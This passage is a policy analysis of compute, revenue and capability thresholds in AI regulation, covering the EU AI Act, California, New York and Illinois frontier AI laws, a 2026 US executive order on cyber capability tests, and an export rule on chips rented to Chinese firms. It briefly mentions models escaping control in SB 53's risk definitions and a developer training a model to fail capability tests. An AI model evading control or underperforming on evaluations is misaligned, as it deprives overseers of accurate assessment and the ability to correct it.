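The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published the study as outside advice and noted that its recommendations are not the Commission's position. Lennart Heim, one of its authors, had already defended compute thresholds in several papers. Another, Jaime Sevilla, works at Epoch AI, which produced much of the data.

Erben and colleagues attribute the weakening link between pre-training compute and capability to reasoning at the time of use, synthetic data and training in which a model learns from its own attempts. Frequent updates also made it harder to tell where one model ended and the next began. To illustrate the growing role of later training, they cite an estimate that about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute went into post-training. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at only 3.75% of pre-training, measured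 in chip-hours. The two figures cover different stages of training, but the gap suggests that such estimates are uncertain even for one of the most open developers.

They still considered training compute the best measure available before deployment, because later techniques seem to work well only on a model with enough pre-training. They concluded that a threshold should pick out the most advanced models of the day rather than track a fixed level of capability. They recommended covering the top 10 to 20 models and raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, since 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk.

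Regulators have reason to lower a threshold over time as methods improve, but also to raise it because their staff is limited. Erben and colleagues favor raising it. For capabilities that spread to smaller models, they would use other legal tools, such as the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold.

That would make designation much more important. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 38% of 10^26 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek estimates is only months behind the leading models in reasoning, was trained with about 10%. The Commission would get no automatic notice of such models, so it would have to identify and assess each one itself.

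A new fixed number would also go out of date. Erben and colleagues put the growth in training compute at four- to fivefold a year, and discuss three ways to keep up:

- **Regular reviews.** The regulator would reconsider the threshold at set intervals, and the study's summary suggests twice a year. Developers could plan around the dates, but they could also time their training runs to avoid a change.
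- **A relative threshold.** The threshold would follow the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. It would adjust automatically, but developers could not be sure where it would be when their own model was finished.
- **Continuous assessment.** A permanent expert body would watch the field and propose changes as needed. This is the option the study tentatively prefers, although it needs the most staff.

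If the largest run used 6.9 × 10^26 FLOP, the level projected earlier for a leading developer in 2026, the relative threshold would be 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it. Setting the threshold requires knowing the size of the largest run, which the companies most likely to be training it keep secret. A leading company could also time its disclosure of a very large run to raise the threshold. As with a fixed threshold, an efficient model close to the frontier could still fall below it.

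None of these options would work if developers stopped enlarging their base models and improved them only through post-training that uses little compute. Capability would then rise while total compute barely changed, and a threshold low enough to cover the improved models would also cover many others. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this, but the apparent, and perhaps temporary, drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 may be an early case.

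### How many models each threshold covers

Any count of the models above a threshold depends on outside estimates, mainly Epoch AI's. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, reports that in April 2025 Epoch AI's figures put about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. When the guidelines came out, at least 201 models were above the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP and another 126 may have been, according to Epoch AI figures in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

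Kumar and Manning forecast how these numbers would grow. They expected the total compute available for AI to increase about 4.1-fold a year and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models. They then divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, and repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The first three columns of figures are running totals, and the last covers only models released in that year.

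| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP | New models within a factor of 10 of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

On these figures, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover 24 models at the end of 2026, close to the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues wanted, and nearly twice as many a year later. Raising the threshold once would postpone the problem by about a year, whereas a relative threshold would bring in a steady 15 or so new models every year. Kumar and Manning point out, however, that if a certain absolute amount of compute makes a model dangerous, a threshold that rises with the frontier will eventually exclude dangerous models.

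The forecast is less certain than its past record suggests. Its 90% ranges contained every count observed from 2020 to 2023, but Kumar and Manning had used data from those same years to build it. For the end of 2024, the forecast gave 23 models above 10^25 and Epoch AI had found 24, but Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to match the data. The underlying database lists only notable models, so the true numbers could be higher. The number of models with duties under the Act could be lower, since some are not available in the EU.

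Erben and colleagues separately projected how many models would be above 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their uncertainty range ran from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide to be much help to an office deciding how many evaluators to hire.

### The threshold in 2026

The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the official text on the AI Act Service Desk, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of changes that mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, took effect that day. It did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

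The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the AI Act gives it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but that it had not committed to doing so by April 2026. He also reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's implementation that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, lists seven milestones from 2025 to 2028. None of them is a change to the threshold, though a draft could still be in preparation.

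The guidelines also appear to be unchanged. In May 2026, the European Commission's page on them still gave the publication date as 18 July 2025. A July 2026 briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026, but the matching day and month suggest that the year is a mistake.

Until the threshold changes, the Commission can correct misclassifications only one model at a time. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue in its notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument and end only when the Commission informs the provider that it has accepted it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The European Commission's FAQ explains this procedure and the one for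 designating models below the threshold, but reports no case in which a provider has succeeded or the Commission has designated a model.

Because the argument for exemption rests on a comparison with the most advanced models, a new model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP should have a better case each year as those models improve. If dozens of providers made that case, however, the AI Office would have to spend time assessing models that a higher threshold would have left out.

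## 2025 and 2026: revenue and capability tests in American law

The United States had a federal compute threshold for less than fifteen months. On 20 January 2025, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service. Developers no longer had to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations. California, New York and Illinois then put the same figure into state law, but added a second test based on a company's revenue. In 2026, the federal government chose a test based on what a model can do, and later a limit on the computing power that Chinese companies can rent.

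### Compute first, then revenue

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

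Every frontier developer has some fairly light duties. It must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents, including any in which losing control of a model injures someone. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

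A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly report to the state on the risks of using its models internally. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Capability therefore matters under SB 53 too, but only for companies that meet the compute and revenue tests, and each company chooses how to measure it.

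The revenue test applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold, so it can only shorten the list of companies with the heavier duties. It does not address dangerous models trained with less compute. A model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fall outside the law even if its developer earned billions. A well-funded start-up with few customers could train a model far above the threshold and have only the lighter duties. Even if its revenue grew rapidly after release, the heavier duties would not apply until the following calendar year.

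An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That version also treated a smaller model as a frontier model if a developer had spent at least $5 million distilling a frontier model's capabilities into it.

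The legislature amended the act in 2026, before it took effect. The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The definitions in the amended text, published by the New York State Senate, do not mention distillation. Only a distilled model's own training compute would therefore seem to count, even if the model it was distilled from is much larger, whereas the European Commission's guidelines add the larger model's compute.

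Illinois adopted the same two tests in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). Of the three states, only Illinois requires yearly independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors will check whether a large developer has complied with the law's transparency and framework rules, but they do not have to test its models for dangerous abilities themselves.

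| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | More than $500 million in the previous year | The same | The same |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Review of the definitions | Yearly, first due by 1 January 2027 | No specific duty, but a yearly report from 2028 may recommend changes to the act | No specific duty, but a yearly report from 2029 may recommend changes to the act |

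New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers in Illinois need a safety framework from 1 January 2028.

SB 1047 would have covered some companies that adapt other developers' models. Under the California and New York laws, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. Under that wording, a company that takes a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^24 of its own does not become a frontier developer, even if it makes the model much more dangerous.

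### Keeping the definitions up to date

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General make adjustments by regulation. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of this power among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Other changes raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits and excluded models below the compute threshold.

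In place of that power, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and consult academics, companies and open-source developers. The law favours definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know before training whether it is covered. A compute threshold fits each of these preferences better than a test of capability does.

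The review's stated aim is to keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier of AI development. If training compute keeps growing, this would probably mean raising the threshold, as Erben and colleagues recommended in Europe. But a higher threshold would not keep the law tied to a fixed level of danger. The legislature was aware of this problem, since it accepted in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

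New York's new AI office can make rules to carry out the state's act and add reporting requirements, but the text gives it no express power to change the 10^26 figure. In Illinois, SB 315 provides only for a general report with recommended changes, if any. A separate bill of the same name, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, would have had a state department review the definitions and recommend updates. Changing the figure in any of the three states will apparently require a new statute, whereas the European Commission can change its threshold by delegated act.

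### The case for regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that whether frontier AI rules apply should depend mainly on characteristics of the developer, such as very large spending on AI research and development, rather than on the compute used for a particular model.

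They argue in part that training compute has become a worse guide to capability since developers turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A frontier company may improve its models in many ways, and a rule that measures single training runs can miss most of them. The company still has to pay for researchers, experiments and chips, so its total spending is harder to keep low.

The other part is that danger can arise inside the company, which might use an unreleased model to speed up its own research or fail to stop a thief from copying its weights and methods. The risk depends on the company's security, staff and management, which affect all its models. Banking law offers a precedent, because regulators supervise a bank as an organisation as well as checking its individual products. SB 53 already takes some of this approach by requiring a large developer's framework to cover security,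 internal governance and internal use.

The main objection to regulating by company is that a small company may build a dangerous model. A specialised tool such as MegaSyn can be built without a large research budget or large revenues. Compute thresholds share this weakness, since both approaches work best for abilities that appear first at a few rich developers.

Spending is also hard to define. A company that makes phones, runs a search engine and trains language models would have to decide which engineers and data centres count as AI research. Outsiders can't easily check the answer, particularly if the company is private or foreign. A rule that covers a whole company also has to include a way to decide which models need expensive tests, or the company will have to test harmless models as thoroughly as its most capable ones.

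The states chose to measure revenue, which is easier to check than research spending but less closely related to the laws' purpose. A laboratory funded by investors can spend billions on research that might produce a dangerous model before it sells anything. Revenue does indicate whether a company can afford lawyers, auditors and a safety team, which is a reasonable basis for deciding who should have the heavier duties.

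### Four measures compared

The number of users is another possible trigger. The EU's Digital Services Act uses it for online platforms, and the AI Act includes the number of business users among the criteria for designating a model. The four measures differ in when a regulator can apply them and in what they miss.

| Measure | When it is known | Cost of measuring it | How a company could manipulate it | How closely it follows risk |
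|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the plan | Low | Stop just below the line, or distil from a larger model | Loosely, and models differ widely in how well they use compute |
| Revenue | At the end of the previous year | Very low, from existing accounts | Delay sales, or split the company if affiliates don't count | Weakly, though it shows who can pay for safeguards |
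| Capability tests | Once at least a partly trained model exists | High, and repeated for new versions | Train the model to fail, or prepare it for known questions | Most closely, for the abilities tested |
| Number of users | After release | Low for an online service, high for a model people download | Choose a convenient definition of a user | Closely for harms that grow with use, poorly for rare misuse |

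A threshold based on the number of users suits harms such as misinformation, where a larger audience usually means more damage. It is a poor trigger for rules about biological weapons, because one capable user may be enough to cause the harm. It also takes effect too late for dangers inside the company, such as the theft of a model before release.

Of the four measures, only capability tests directly assess what a model can do, though a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability. A sensible rule could keep compute as the first filter and tests as the basis for restrictions, and add revenue to judge how much paperwork a developer can handle.

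### Classified tests of cyber capability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), selects models by capability and contains no compute threshold. It directed several agencies to develop, within 60 days, a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

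The framework described in the order is voluntary for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners would get early access to help protect critical infrastructure. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or advance clearance for new models.

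A capability test can find models that a compute threshold misses. If reinforcement learning improved a model's ability to exploit software flaws as much as it improved DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mathematics, a test could detect the change, while the operation count would barely increase. A test would also leave out a very large model with no unusual cyber skills.

The developer gets much less notice, however, because nobody can test a model before it exists. The order allows for models still under development, so a developer could submit a partly trained version, but later training might change the result. With a classified threshold, the developer may also be unable to judge for itself how close its model is. Under the order, agencies should share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much to disclose.

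Keeping the test secret stops developers from training models on its questions and avoids publishing difficult hacking tasks that could help attackers. But outside researchers can't check whether the tasks are realistic, whether the testers tried hard enough, or whether the threshold was moved for political reasons. By contrast, anyone can read the number 10^26 in a statute and argue about it, even if only the developer knows how much compute it used. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes the order as a shift from public discussion of AI safety towards operational national security assessment.

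The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order's criteria cover only cyber capabilities, so a model could be dangerous in biology without qualifying. The service also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the voluntary framework is not the government's only means of acting on a model that worries it.

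### Computing power rented to Chinese companies

The federal government returned to counting hardware in November 2026, for a different purpose. American export rules had stopped companies based in China from buying the most advanced AI chips, but they could apparently rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

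On 16 November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to close this route. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides or will provide more than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance (TPP) to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another restricted country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the restriction also covers installed chips if a data centre later starts using them for such a customer. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November.

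The bureau has markedly changed its policy. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier guidance that providing computing capacity as a service was outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rules already covered computing power supplied to Chinese companies from third countries.

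TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same at either precision. A TPP of 12 million therefore equals about 760 H100 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives about 750.

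Dividing 12 million by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. That is less than a hundredth of the cluster size that Executive Order 14110 had made companies report. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so at 40% utilisation the chips would perform:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

A Chinese company that rented just under the limit for a year could therefore train a model with close to 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. It could use nearly twice as much in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation.

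| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time needed at the limit, with 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pre-training | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 4 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pre-training | 9.7 × 10^24 | Just over a year |
| The American states' threshold | 10^26 | More than 10 years |

The similarity to the European figure may be a coincidence. The rule limits how much computing power a customer has at one time, not the number of operations in a training run. A company could stay under 12 million units for two years and use twice the compute it could in one. A company that rented 1,000 H100s only to answer customers' questions would exceed the limit without training anything.

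The rule therefore covers inference as well as training, which a threshold on training compute cannot do. The regulator also doesn't need to find out how long a run lasted or which operations count towards a model. The supplier mainly has to learn who the customer is and how many chips it can use. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

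This makes the rule closer to regulation by company than to a test of risk. Apart from an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, the rule depends more on the customer's nationality than on what its models can do. The limit also applies to a single data centre or to linked ones that share resources or workloads, so a company could apparently rent chips up to the limit at each of several unconnected sites. It would struggle to use them for one large training run, because the chips would have to exchange results constantly, but it could run separate experiments or serve different groups of users.
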